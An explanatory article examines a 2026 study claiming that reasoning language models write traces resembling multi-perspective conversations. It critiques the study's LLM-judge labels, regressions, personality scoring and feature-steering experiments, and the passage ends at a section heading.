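# The 2026 "societies of thought" study and theories of collective intelligence

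## What the study claims, and the background needed to follow it

A society of thought is a stretch of text in which a single AI language model simulates a discussion among several points of view while it works on a problem. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term in this sense. The study looked at reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer and do better on hard problems than models without that training. The usual explanation is that more text means more computation. Kim and colleagues accept that more computation helps, but argue that the content of the extra text matters too. They say much of it resembles people questioning and correcting one another, and that this partly explains why the answers improve.

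The five authors, Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai, Nino Scherrer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Evans, come from Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. They borrow heavily from the study of human teams. Their main comparison is with collective intelligence, a group's capacity to solve problems, which researchers study as distinct from its members' ability. They also cite the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who explained intelligence as a "society of mind", the product of many simple interacting processes.

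The study defines a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives", with conversational roles that make the perspectives compete, which widens the range of ideas. A single copy of a model writes the whole exchange as one continuous text with no speakers' names, unlike the systems other researchers build, in which several copies of a model read and answer one another. A perspective is a point of view that a reader, in practice another AI model, can identify in that text.

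One example comes from a chemistry question about the number of distinct kinds of hydrogen atom in the final product of four successive reactions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, likened one of the ingredients to a benzene compound and later wrote: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, made no such correction and gave a wrong answer. In another task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. Its trace contains a proposed wording followed by an objection: "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original." The objection reads equally well as an editor's note on a colleague's draft or as a writer's check on their own.

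### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It bases each new token on all the text so far, including its own output, so it can use intermediate results it has written in later steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when prompted to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies trained models to write out such steps without that prompt. The text a model writes before its answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

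Developers produce a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the kind of text it wrote in high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. Over many rounds, patterns that tend to precede correct answers spread. The score can be very simple. For a training experiment of their own, modelled on the scheme behind DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues used

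R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

where accuracy is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer each sit between the proper markers. A correct attempt in the right format scores 1, a wrong one in the right format 0.1. Style earns nothing. If questions and self-corrections multiply under such a rule, they do so without any direct reward. They need not come from nowhere, though. A base model, the raw model before any of this training, has already absorbed a great deal of human conversation from its training text, and reinforcement learning can turn a rare style into a common one.

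An instruction-tuned model starts from the same kind of base model, but its developers train it to follow instructions and give it no special training in reasoning at length. It can still write out steps when a prompt asks for them. The study's main comparisons pair a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model and have 671 billion parameters each (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets). QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, share a smaller base model with 32 billion parameters. Pairing removes differences in size and in the original training text. Other differences remain, because developers usually put a model through several rounds of further training and seldom change only one thing between paired models. The researchers' own training runs matter because the researchers controlled what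 differed, even though the models were far smaller.

Researchers disagree about how much a trace reveals about a model's workings. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the generated text improves results but doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without harm. The magazine describes several experiments consistent with her view. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that when open reasoning models answered mathematics questions, between 30% and 60% of the written steps had minimal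 causal effect on the answer.

Given this evidence, readers can't treat a trace as a record of a discussion that took place inside the model, though its conversational parts may still help the model reach an answer. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine also accepted that negative results from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Kim and colleagues' evidence on naturally occurring traces may not carry over either, because it comes from two open models that newer ones have since overtaken. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the analysis on the leading commercial models, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces.

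### Judges, features and steering

The study relies on an LLM judge, a language model that researchers use to label or score another model's text. Kim and colleagues gave each trace to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had it count four conversational behaviours: question and answer, perspective shift, conflict of perspectives, and reconciliation. Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained and filled in a short personality questionnaire on behalf of each one. The study's description of a "critical verifier" low in agreeableness is therefore one model's classification of another model's text.

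At each token, every layer of a model produces activations, a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and infer what it stands for from the passages in which it is active. The dictionary in this study has 32,768 features and belongs to one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The authors selected one feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversational settings.

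Feature steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + s · d

Here h is the original activation at a given token, d is the feature's direction, and s is the strength the experimenter sets. A positive s pushes the text towards whatever the feature stands for, and a negative s pushes it away. Counting labels in finished traces can reveal only correlations, but steering is an intervention, so if accuracy changes, the added direction caused the change. This doesn't show that conversation caused it, because the direction may also affect the model in other ways.

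### Three claims in one

The study's headline runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The traces of reasoning models look like conversations, much more so than the traces of instruction-tuned models.
2. The conversational form helps to cause the better answers.
3. The result parallels collective intelligence in human groups.

The claim that reasoning traces resemble conversations is the easiest to check. Kim and colleagues compared models on the same 8,262 problems, controlled for trace length, and found conversational behaviours far more often in the reasoning models. It is still unclear how much we can infer from labelling these behaviours as conversational.

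It is harder to establish that conversation improves accuracy, because conversational turns and useful steps in problem solving often use the same words. The authors give "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of conflict between perspectives, but a model also writes this when it drops a failed approach, which would help even a solver that had never had a conversation. The authors recognise this and count checking and backtracking separately from conversation. They argue that conversation improves accuracy partly by prompting such steps and partly on its own. Their evidence is that steering roughly doubled accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, and that small models first trained on dialogues improved faster in later training than those first trained on monologues.

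They write in the abstract that enhanced reasoning "emerges" from simulated interaction, but in the discussion they write only that the social structure of reasoning "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it might be more than a by-product. The weaker wording fits what they tested better. They intervened on models of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, with an arithmetic puzzle as the main task, while the advantage they need to explain was in much larger models, across six collections of problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields.

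The authors suggest an analogy with human groups. They draw on research which found that groups often reason better than individuals, especially when members differ in knowledge or temperament and voice real disagreement, and they point to similar variety among the perspectives in a trace. The analogy could fail even if the other two claims hold. People in a group have lived different lives and know different things, whereas the perspectives in a trace all come from one set of parameters and each can draw on all the preceding text. Theories of collective intelligence differ on whether that would matter, because some attribute the benefit of a group to the variety of methods its members bring, others to the arguments they have, and others to errors that cancel out.

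### A simulated group, or one mind simulating a group

Kim and colleagues leave open what a society of thought is. A trace might be "discourse among simulated human groups", in which case the perspectives do the reasoning and the model only hosts them. Or it might be the product of a single computational mind imagining a discussion, as a novelist writes both sides of a quarrel. They add that the distinction is also unclear in people, since thinkers such as Mikhail Bakhtin and George Herbert Mead held that individual thought is itself an internalized conversation.

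Neutrality is reasonable for a study that mostly measures text, but it leaves unclear which research the third claim should be compared with. Research on team composition is the natural comparison if a trace is a simulated group. If it is one mind's simulation, experiments in which a single person argues against their own first answer are a better comparison, and the benefits there may be smaller or have other causes.

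The authors' two options leave out a third reading. Kambhampati's working hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine reports it, is that the tokens of a trace work like mumbling to jog one's memory, making a good answer more likely to come next whatever the tokens mean. On that view, a trace could have the form of a conversation without any discussion at any level. Press coverage tended to skip this possibility. The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* described the voices as "essentially arguing with each other" within the model's reasoning, though it also reported the authors' neutrality.

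### Publication record

Kim and colleagues released the study as a preprint, before formal review, on 15 January 2026. The notice for Comet's *Live Paper Reading*, a talk by Evans that March, described the study as under review at *Nature*.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (Seoul, July 2026) also lists *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, with the preprint's abstract but without its track. The paper probably appeared at a workshop or side event, where review is usually lighter than for the main conference. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) omits it from the company's accepted papers but includes another paper by Lai and Evans and one by Scherrer, so an oversight is unlikely. Workshop papers were common, making up 4,943 of the 10,815 entries in *icml 2026*, a Hugging Face dataset that David Bellamy compiled from the conference site.

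Google's publication page, which lists the work under Kim, Evans and Lai (2026), carries a different draft of the abstract. That draft attributes "over 60%" of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage to social behaviours. The preprint's abstract gives no percentage, and in its supporting analysis these behaviours explain more than 20% of accuracy. The two figures may not measure the same quantity, and the page does not show how the authors calculated the larger one. Google's version also reports that training on dialogues speeds up learning even when the dialogues end in wrong answers. In the preprint, the authors trained only on dialogues that reached the right answer.

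## What counts as a conversation or a perspective in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace doesn't name its speakers, so the claim that reasoning models write conversations depends on how accurately Gemini, the study's LLM judge, labelled the text. Besides the four conversational behaviours, Kim and colleagues had Gemini count twelve roles taken from research on small groups.

### Four behaviours and twelve roles

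Kim and colleagues defined the four conversational behaviours themselves and gave Gemini sample phrases for three of them:

- Question and answer: the text poses a question and later answers it ("Why...? Because...").
- Perspective shift: the text moves to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: the text disagrees with another perspective, corrects it or is in tension with it ("No, actually...").
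- Reconciliation: the text combines conflicting views or resolves them ("So perhaps both are true if...").

Little in these definitions requires a second party. Another sample phrase for question and answer, "Let's try X...? This gives us Y", also fits someone testing an idea alone. A solver who gives up on algebra and draws a diagram has made a perspective shift. The first two definitions include the words "as in conversations", but the paper doesn't explain how a judge should tell a conversational change of approach from any other.

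The other, older scheme is Interaction Process Analysis, which the sociologist Robert F. Bales published in 1950 in "A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction". It sorts what people do in a group into twelve roles. Six concern the task, such as asking for an opinion or giving a suggestion, and six concern how members treat one another. Bales designed the categories for groups of several people, but Kim and colleagues applied them to reasoning traces, where it is in question whether there is more than one participant.

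They combined the twelve roles into four groups: asking, giving, positive and negative. The table paraphrases what Gemini looked for and gives the average number of instances per trace in the two matched pairs of models.

| Group | Role | What Gemini counted | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks for orientation | Requests for information or confirmation | 2.67 | 0.01 | 2.19 | 0.01 |
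| Ask | Asks for opinion | Requests for evaluation or analysis | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Ask | Asks for suggestion | Requests for possible ways to act | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Give | Gives orientation | Facts, repetition, clarification | 29.67 | 8.26 | 26.17 | 7.00 |
| Give | Gives opinion | Evaluation, analysis, wishes | 19.25 | 4.15 | 21.72 | 3.09 |
| Give | Gives suggestion | Directions such as "let us..." | 9.04 | 2.23 | 13.05 | 2.17 |
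| Positive | Shows solidarity | Raising another's status, helping | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Positive | Shows tension release | Jokes, laughter, satisfaction | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Positive | Agrees | Acceptance, understanding | 3.59 | 0.18 | 3.50 | 0.04 |
| Negative | Disagrees | Rejection, withholding help | 2.56 | 0.49 | 3.09 | 0.16 |
| Negative | Shows tension | Uncertainty, asking for help | 3.82 | 0.14 | 9.65 | 0.03 |
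| Negative | Shows antagonism | Lowering another's status, self-assertion | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction-tuned models' traces contain almost no questions, while the reasoning models' traces contain several each. But solidarity and antagonism, the two roles that most plainly need another person, average 0.00 in both reasoning models. Tension makes up about 60% of the "negative" instances in DeepSeek-R1's traces and 76% in QwQ-32B's, but it includes any expression of uncertainty, which a solver working alone would also produce.

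Even the rare antagonism labels are doubtful. In the task about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini labeled one of DeepSeek-R1's draft answers, "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze", as antagonism. The sentence is about hatred, but nobody in the trace attacks anyone.

### How often the labels appear

The 8,262 problems came from existing test collections and ranged from Boolean expressions and murder mysteries to graduate-level science. Besides the two matched pairs, Kim and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned Llama models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each of the six models attempted every problem once, producing 49,572 traces. In the paper's printed examples, the instruction-tuned model and the reasoning model received the same request to write out their steps before answering.

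Reasoning models write much longer traces, and a longer text has more room for any behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore fitted a regression for each behaviour:

Y_ij = Σ_m β_m Model_m,ij + γ log(Len_ij) + α + μ_i + ε_ij

Y_ij is 1 if trace j on problem i contains the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. Model_m,ij is 1 if model m wrote the trace, and Len_ij is the trace's length in words. μ_i is a "fixed effect" that accounts for everything specific to problem i, such as its topic and difficulty, so that the regression compares models on the same problem. α is a constant and ε_ij is the leftover error. β_m is the difference between model m and its instruction-tuned partner in the share of traces that contain the behaviour more than once, after adjusting for length. A β_m of 0.345 means that model m's share is 34.5 percentage points higher.

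| Behaviour or role group | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Perspective shift | 0.213 | 0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0.012 (not significant) | 0.293 |
| Reconciliation | 0.191 | 0.344 |
| Ask | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| Give | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Positive | 0.278 | 0.312 |
| Negative | 0.162 | 0.450 |

Most of these gaps are wide, and model size doesn't explain them, since all four instruction-tuned models scored low whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion.

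The exception is conflict of perspectives in DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues report that model's coefficients for the other three behaviours in the main text, but give this one only in the supplement, where it is 0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.027, p = 0.127). DeepSeek-R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as DeepSeek-V3's, 3.19 against 1.50 on average, but the difference nearly disappears when the regression adjusts for length.

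This omission matters because Kim and colleagues define a society of thought partly by the competition between its perspectives, and DeepSeek-R1 is their leading example. They introduced the length control to show that their findings don't come from length, and the other three behaviours survive it. The control may be too strict, because disagreement may be what makes a trace long, in which case holding length constant removes part of the real effect. The coefficient for negative roles isn't clear evidence of conflict either, since it mixes disagreement with uncertainty. For its length, a DeepSeek-R1 trace contains more questions, more changes of approach and more reconciliation than a DeepSeek-V3 trace, but not detectably more conflict, while QwQ-32B shows all four effects.

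Kim and colleagues also argue that the roles are reciprocal, as they would be in a dialogue. They measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of traces containing both roles of a pair divided by the number containing either. Reasoning models score higher for asking paired with giving and for positive paired with negative. The asking and giving result adds little, because nearly every trace gives information, so the index depends mainly on whether the trace asks for any. Its coefficient for DeepSeek-R1 should then match the 0.189 for asking alone. Kim and colleagues instead report 0.222 for that pair, and 0.189 for the positive and negative pair, with the same confidence interval as for asking alone. They have probably swapped the two labels.

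The behaviours are also more common on harder problems. Conflicts averaged 6.57 per trace on one set of graduate-level science questions and 0.50 on Boolean expressions. The authors take this as a sign that models use conversational reasoning when a problem requires it. But these averages don't adjust for trace length, and the pattern has exceptions. Gemini rated one group of logical deduction puzzles the easiest, at 1.08 on a seven-point scale, yet they averaged 3.12 conflicts, more than the 2.05 for problems about logical fallacies, which it rated 4.15.

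### Counting perspectives and giving them personalities

To count perspectives, Gemini read the whole trace with instructions to identify its "distinct perspectives (agents or voices)". The instructions list possible signs of a perspective, including words such as "but", "wait" and "actually", corrections, movement between subproblems, and shifts between roles such as setting up a problem, calculating and verifying. Gemini had to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary.

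By that standard, a pupil who sets up a sum, does it and checks the result could count as three perspectives. Kim and colleagues also note that earlier research had linked "wait", "but" and "however" to the checking and backtracking typical of reasoning models. A judge that treats such words as signs of a new voice will tend to find more voices in those models' traces, regardless of why the words appear. In the study's chart, the reasoning models average roughly three perspectives per trace and the instruction-tuned models between one and two.

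Gemini then filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire as each perspective would, choosing one of five answers from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". The questionnaire measures the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety) and openness to experience. Each trait's score is the average of two items and ranges from 1 to 5. Gemini also wrote a short description of each perspective's expertise, then assigned every part of the trace to one perspective.

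The chemistry question about hydrogen atoms shows the result. Gemini found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's trace:

| Perspective | Function, as Gemini described it | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Breaks down the problem and predicts each step | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Associative expert | Recalls similar reactions | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
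| Visualiser | Tries to build and name the molecules | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Critical verifier | Re-examines assumptions and finds errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pragmatist | Weighs the answer choices and decides | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The planner restates the question and likens one ingredient to a benzene compound. The verifier answers that the ingredient "is not aromatic; it's a simple diene", meaning it lacks benzene's special ring of electrons. The visualiser tries to work out where the side groups attach. The associative expert recalls a known reaction in which a benzene compound turns into o-xylylene, a short-lived and very reactive molecule. The verifier objects that the starting material isn't benzene, then works out that it could still form o-xylylene by losing atoms. A later turn begins "Yes, that makes sense" and builds on this.

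The verifier's objection is useful because it leads to a reason for a step that had rested on a loose analogy. The paper prints the trace only as far as the second of the four reactions, so readers can't see whether DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer.

The two kinds of label in the example are also inconsistent. Gemini assigned a passage about sodium iodide entirely to the associative expert but counted five conflicts of perspectives in it. In DeepSeek-V3's attempt at the sentence-rewriting task, Gemini found only one perspective, but also one conflict and one reconciliation. The behaviour counts and the perspective counts come from separate prompts and don't have to agree, so a "conflict of perspectives" can be a change of position within a single perspective.

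#### The two diversity formulas

For each personality trait j, Kim and colleagues define diversity as the standard deviation of the scores within a trace:

P_j = √[ (1/N) Σ_i (v_ij − v̄_j)² ]

N is the number of perspectives, v_ij is the score of perspective i on trait j, and v̄_j is the average score on that trait. In the chemistry trace, the agreeableness scores are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3. Their average is 3, the squared differences from it add up to 6, and P is √(6/5), or about 1.10. The verifier's score of 1 contributes 4 of that 6. For neuroticism, P is about 1.47, mostly because of the visualiser. If a trace has only one perspective, P is 0 for every trait.

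For expertise, the authors ran each description through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then computed

E = √[ (1/N) Σ_i (1 − cos(e_i, ē)) ]

where e_i is the embedding of description i, ē is the average of the embeddings in the trace, and cos(e_i, ē) is the cosine of the angle between them. If every description means the same thing, each cosine is 1 and E is 0. The more the descriptions differ, the larger E becomes. In the text the authors call E a mean cosine distance, although their formula takes the square root of that mean.

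Both reasoning models scored higher on expertise diversity than the models they were compared with, by 0.179 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.250 for QwQ-32B. The personality results, which control for the number of perspectives, differ by trait. The reasoning models' perspectives were more diverse in neuroticism (0.567 and 0.825) and agreeableness (0.297 and 0.490), more diverse by smaller margins in extraversion and openness, and less diverse in conscientiousness (−0.291 and −0.402). Kim and colleagues point out that this pattern resembles the mix of personalities that some research associates with successful human teams.

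The pattern of diversity could arise simply because reasoning traces contain checks and hedges among their calculations, and the questionnaire scores these differently. One of its two agreeableness items asks whether the subject "tends to find fault with others", so a passage of error-checking will almost inevitably score low on agreeableness. One of its neuroticism items asks whether the subject "gets nervous easily", so a passage full of "maybe" and "I'm not sure" will score high on neuroticism. Conscientiousness depends partly on whether the subject "does a thorough job", which fits most passages of careful working.

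### Checks on the judge

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini's labels by comparing its counts with those of one human rater and of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. Across the four behaviours and four groups of roles, Gemini's agreement averaged 0.756 with the human and 0.875 with GPT-5.2. Agreement with the human was highest for positive roles (0.870) and conflict (0.864) and lowest for question and answer (0.634). The sample seems to have been 80 traces, 50 of them from a small model that the researchers trained on arithmetic puzzles.

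These respectable figures make it unlikely that Gemini labelled at random, and they show that different raters can apply the definitions consistently. But raters could agree even if the definitions didn't pick out conversation, because a human who counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives is following the same instructions as Gemini.

The "societies of thought" study tested how well Gemini identifies perspectives on the Intelligence Squared Debates Corpus, which contains transcripts of 1,196 debates among two to eight people. Gemini received each transcript as a single block of text, without the speakers' names, and had to recover the speakers. Its estimates of the number of speakers and the number of turns had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.89 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69%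 with four. The average was 73% when weighted to match the number of perspectives Gemini had found in reasoning traces.

Gemini can separate real speakers fairly well, but every text in the test had at least two of them, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini finds several speakers where there is only one. Testing that would require texts such as a mathematician's scratch notes, or an essay whose author raises objections and answers them. If Gemini found four perspectives in such a text, then finding four in a reasoning trace would mean little. Gemini often found just one perspective in the instruction-tuned models' traces, so it doesn't always find several. But those traces contain few of the words that its instructions list as signs of a new perspective, so it may have been distinguishing two styles of writing rather than counting perspectives.

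The prompt for dividing up a text also carries over instructions that suit a debate, such as marking "moderator interjections" and time warnings as separate segments. It has Gemini identify each turn by its first ten words, but two sentences in the sentence-rewriting trace share their first ten words. The turn that should begin at the second apparently begins at the first, and a long stretch of text appears twice under different perspectives. This doesn't affect the behaviour counts, which come from whole traces, but it makes the assignment of passages to perspectives less reliable.

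The other measures have weaker support. Expertise diversity correlated moderately (0.55) with the diversity of the debaters' real biographies. The personality findings are far from established, because the study reports no comparable check for the personality scores, and the biographies in the debate corpus could not have provided one on their own.

Kim and colleagues also looked for diversity in activations. They ran traces through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to count how many features related to personality, and how many related to expertise, became active. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated more of both. A longer text has more chances to activate any given feature, but Kim and colleagues describe no control for length in this comparison, though they do describe one when they report how steering affects diversity.

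The sorting of features is also questionable. Kim and colleagues sorted them by having one language model score short descriptions written by another. In the dictionary for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which they sorted the same way, feature 26139 appears in the personality list as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and in the expertise list as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties", with identical activation rates. The traces were attempts at arithmetic puzzles, so the mathematical description seems more likely to be right. Feature 14476 also appears in both lists with different descriptions.

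### What might lie behind the labels

Even if the labels are broadly right, they don't show what happens inside the model. Certain phrases may simply help it solve problems, an idea close to Kambhampati's comparison of traces to mumbling. Training may instead have produced internal representations of different kinds of reasoner, which become active in turn and exchange information. Or the model may work on several hypotheses internally, which read like a discussion when written out as a single sequence of text.

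If a model contains internal reasoners, something planner-like inside it should weaken and something verifier-like should strengthen when the text moves from planning to checking. Researchers could test this by examining the model's activations.

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, ran an experiment close to this. They started from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 theory of mathematical problem solving, which divides a person's work into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. They turned eight episodes into eight "personas": interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. To find a direction for each, they had a model answer under a prompt that encourages the trait ("Respond like a strategic planner.") and under one that suppresses it ("Do not plan or outline."). The difference between the average activations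 is the persona's direction, v. At each token they measured how far the activation a points along it:

s = ⟨v, a⟩ / ‖v‖

The paper calls the eight scores, tracked across a whole trace, the polylogue. It states that the word doesn't imply separate agents or voices in the model.

Their personas aren't the perspectives that Gemini identified, and they don't cite Kim and colleagues, but the two vocabularies overlap a good deal. Gemini's chemistry perspectives include a planner and a verifier, and its instructions list problem setup, calculation and verification as roles. In Schoenfeld's terms, these activities are stages in one solver's work.

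Herrmann and colleagues tested three reasoning models and one instruction-tuned model, each with between 8 and about 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Another language model labelled every paragraph with one of the eight personas. The researchers then ranked the personas by their scores in each paragraph's activations. A paragraph scored 1 if its labelled persona ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on, and the researchers averaged these scores over all paragraphs. A random ranking would average 0.34. A ranking that ignores the activations and always puts the most common labels first averaged between 0.49 and 0.59, depending on the model.

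The activations did better than that simple ranking in only two of the four models, scoring 0.54 against 0.49 in Phi-4-reasoning and 0.51 against 0.50 in a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In the instruction-tuned model they scored 0.35, barely above chance. Herrmann and colleagues call the overall agreement weak. They also found almost no paragraphs of exploration in the instruction-tuned model's text, although the explorer direction was active in that model much as it was in the reasoning models. Either the model explores without writing it down, or the direction doesn't represent exploration.

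The scores could predict correct answers, but not clearly better than scores along eight random directions in the same activations. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the predictive signal therefore can't be attributed to what the personas mean. Steering the models along the persona directions raised accuracy by between 0.8 and 4.4 percentage points in three models but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

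These results don't rule out internal reasoners. The eight directions overlap so much that they amount to only two to four independent ones, and a single paragraph can explore, solve and verify at once, which would lower the agreement with a single label. A better set of directions might match the labels more closely. But the closest test available so far gives little support to the idea that a role visible in the text corresponds to a distinct role in the activations. The test also doesn't check Kim and colleagues' counts on other systems, because Herrmann and colleagues used different labels.

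## Whether the conversational form causes better answers

Reasoning models write more conversational traces than instruction-tuned models and also give better answers. The same training produced both differences, so one may not have caused the other. To show that the conversational form helps, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the problem solving the same. Kim and colleagues steered one feature of a model, fitted a statistical model to their collection of traces, and trained small models on dialogues and monologues.

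### Steering with a surprise feature

To find a feature to steer, Kim and colleagues searched the dictionary for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. For each feature, they sampled about 50 passages of general text where it was active, and a small Gemini model judged whether each passage came from a conversation or from one person's thought. They kept features that had more than half their passages from conversations and were active mostly within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they picked feature 30939, the marker of surprise or realisation, because research on human talk links expressions of surprise to changes of viewpoint. Conversations made up 65.7% of its passages, which puts it in the top 1% of features.

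Feature 30939 is normally active on 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,250. The researchers added its direction to the activations of layer 15 at every token, with a strength s of 10 or −10. This constant addition is far from anything the model would encounter in ordinary text. Accuracy fell at strengths of 15 and −15. The researchers attribute this to excessive steering and excluded those runs.

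The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, a solver might start with 30 − 25 = 5, multiply by 4 to get 20, see that this is too small, and go back. Adding the 3 before multiplying works, since (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Four numbers can form 7,680 expressions (24 orders × 5 ways of placing brackets × 64 choices of operations), many of them equivalent, so finding a solution can take a long search even though checking one is quick.

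On 1,024 of these puzzles, the unsteered model scored 27.1%. It scored 54.8% with the surprise feature amplified and 23.8% with it suppressed. The study also counted conversational behaviours and four "cognitive behaviours" from a 2025 paper by Gandhi and colleagues on the habits that help language models learn to reason. The four are verification (checking a result against the target), backtracking (abandoning a failed path), subgoal setting (aiming for an intermediate result) and backward chaining (working back from the target). The table gives the change from the unsteered model, with behaviours counted per trace.

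| Measure | Feature suppressed (s = −10) | Feature amplified (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.3 points | +27.7 points |
| Question and answer | −0.83 | +2.20 |
| Perspective shift | −0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflict of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 |
| Subgoal setting | −0.17 | +0.62 |
| Backward chaining | −0.35 | +0.81 |

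Steering caused the rise in accuracy, but it is much less clear that disagreement was the reason. Suppressing the feature removed more conflict than amplifying it added, yet suppression lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, while amplification raised it by 27.7. Perspective shifts and backtracking also changed by similar amounts in both directions. Conflict might still be the reason if its effect on accuracy isn't proportional, but amplifying the feature probably changed something else too.

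The length of the trace is one other possible cause of the better answers. The authors adjusted for length in their figures for the four conversational behaviours and the diversity of active features, but they report no such adjustment for accuracy.

The example printed in the paper shows why this matters. The task was to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered model wrote one short paragraph and gave an equation containing 2.5, 1.5 and 3, none of which it was allowed to use. The steered model began "Okay, so I have this problem", tried many combinations, separated by "Wait" or "Another idea", and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Its trace is so long that the paper omits the middle.

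In a puzzle like this, persistence can raise the score by itself. If each new combination has a chance p of being right, then the chance of solving the puzzle in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Raising accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% takes about 2.5 times as many attempts, whatever the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The calculation is crude, because it treats all puzzles as equally hard and all attempts as independent. But it shows that accuracy could double without any improvement in the quality of the attempts. Amplifying the feature added nearly six verifications per trace, and in Countdown a verification usually means the model has tried another combination.

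The feature may therefore switch on long reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B had already learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long traces. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues put a related idea in the title of a 2025 paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* ("thinking models" are reasoning models). If they are right, steering the model towards "Oh!" or "Wait" could help because it has learned to keep working after such words. A good test would be to make the unsteered model keep trying until it had used as many tokens as the steered one, and then compare their scores.

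Kim and colleagues tested whether steering any feature would have the same effect. They steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, trying each on 16 puzzles. Steering the conversational features led to scores that were 4.17 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). This is evidence that the kind of feature matters, but the difference is much smaller than the 27.7-point effect of feature 30939. Most of that effect must come from something more specific than the feature being conversational.

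Even the 4.17 points are hard to interpret. The conversational features had to be active both in conversations and near the start of a sentence, but the authors describe no such condition for the other features. Words that open a sentence, such as "so", "but" and "next", often direct an argument even when nobody else is taking part. A fairer comparison would have matched the two groups of features on where in the sentence they are active.

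### Splitting the advantage into pathways

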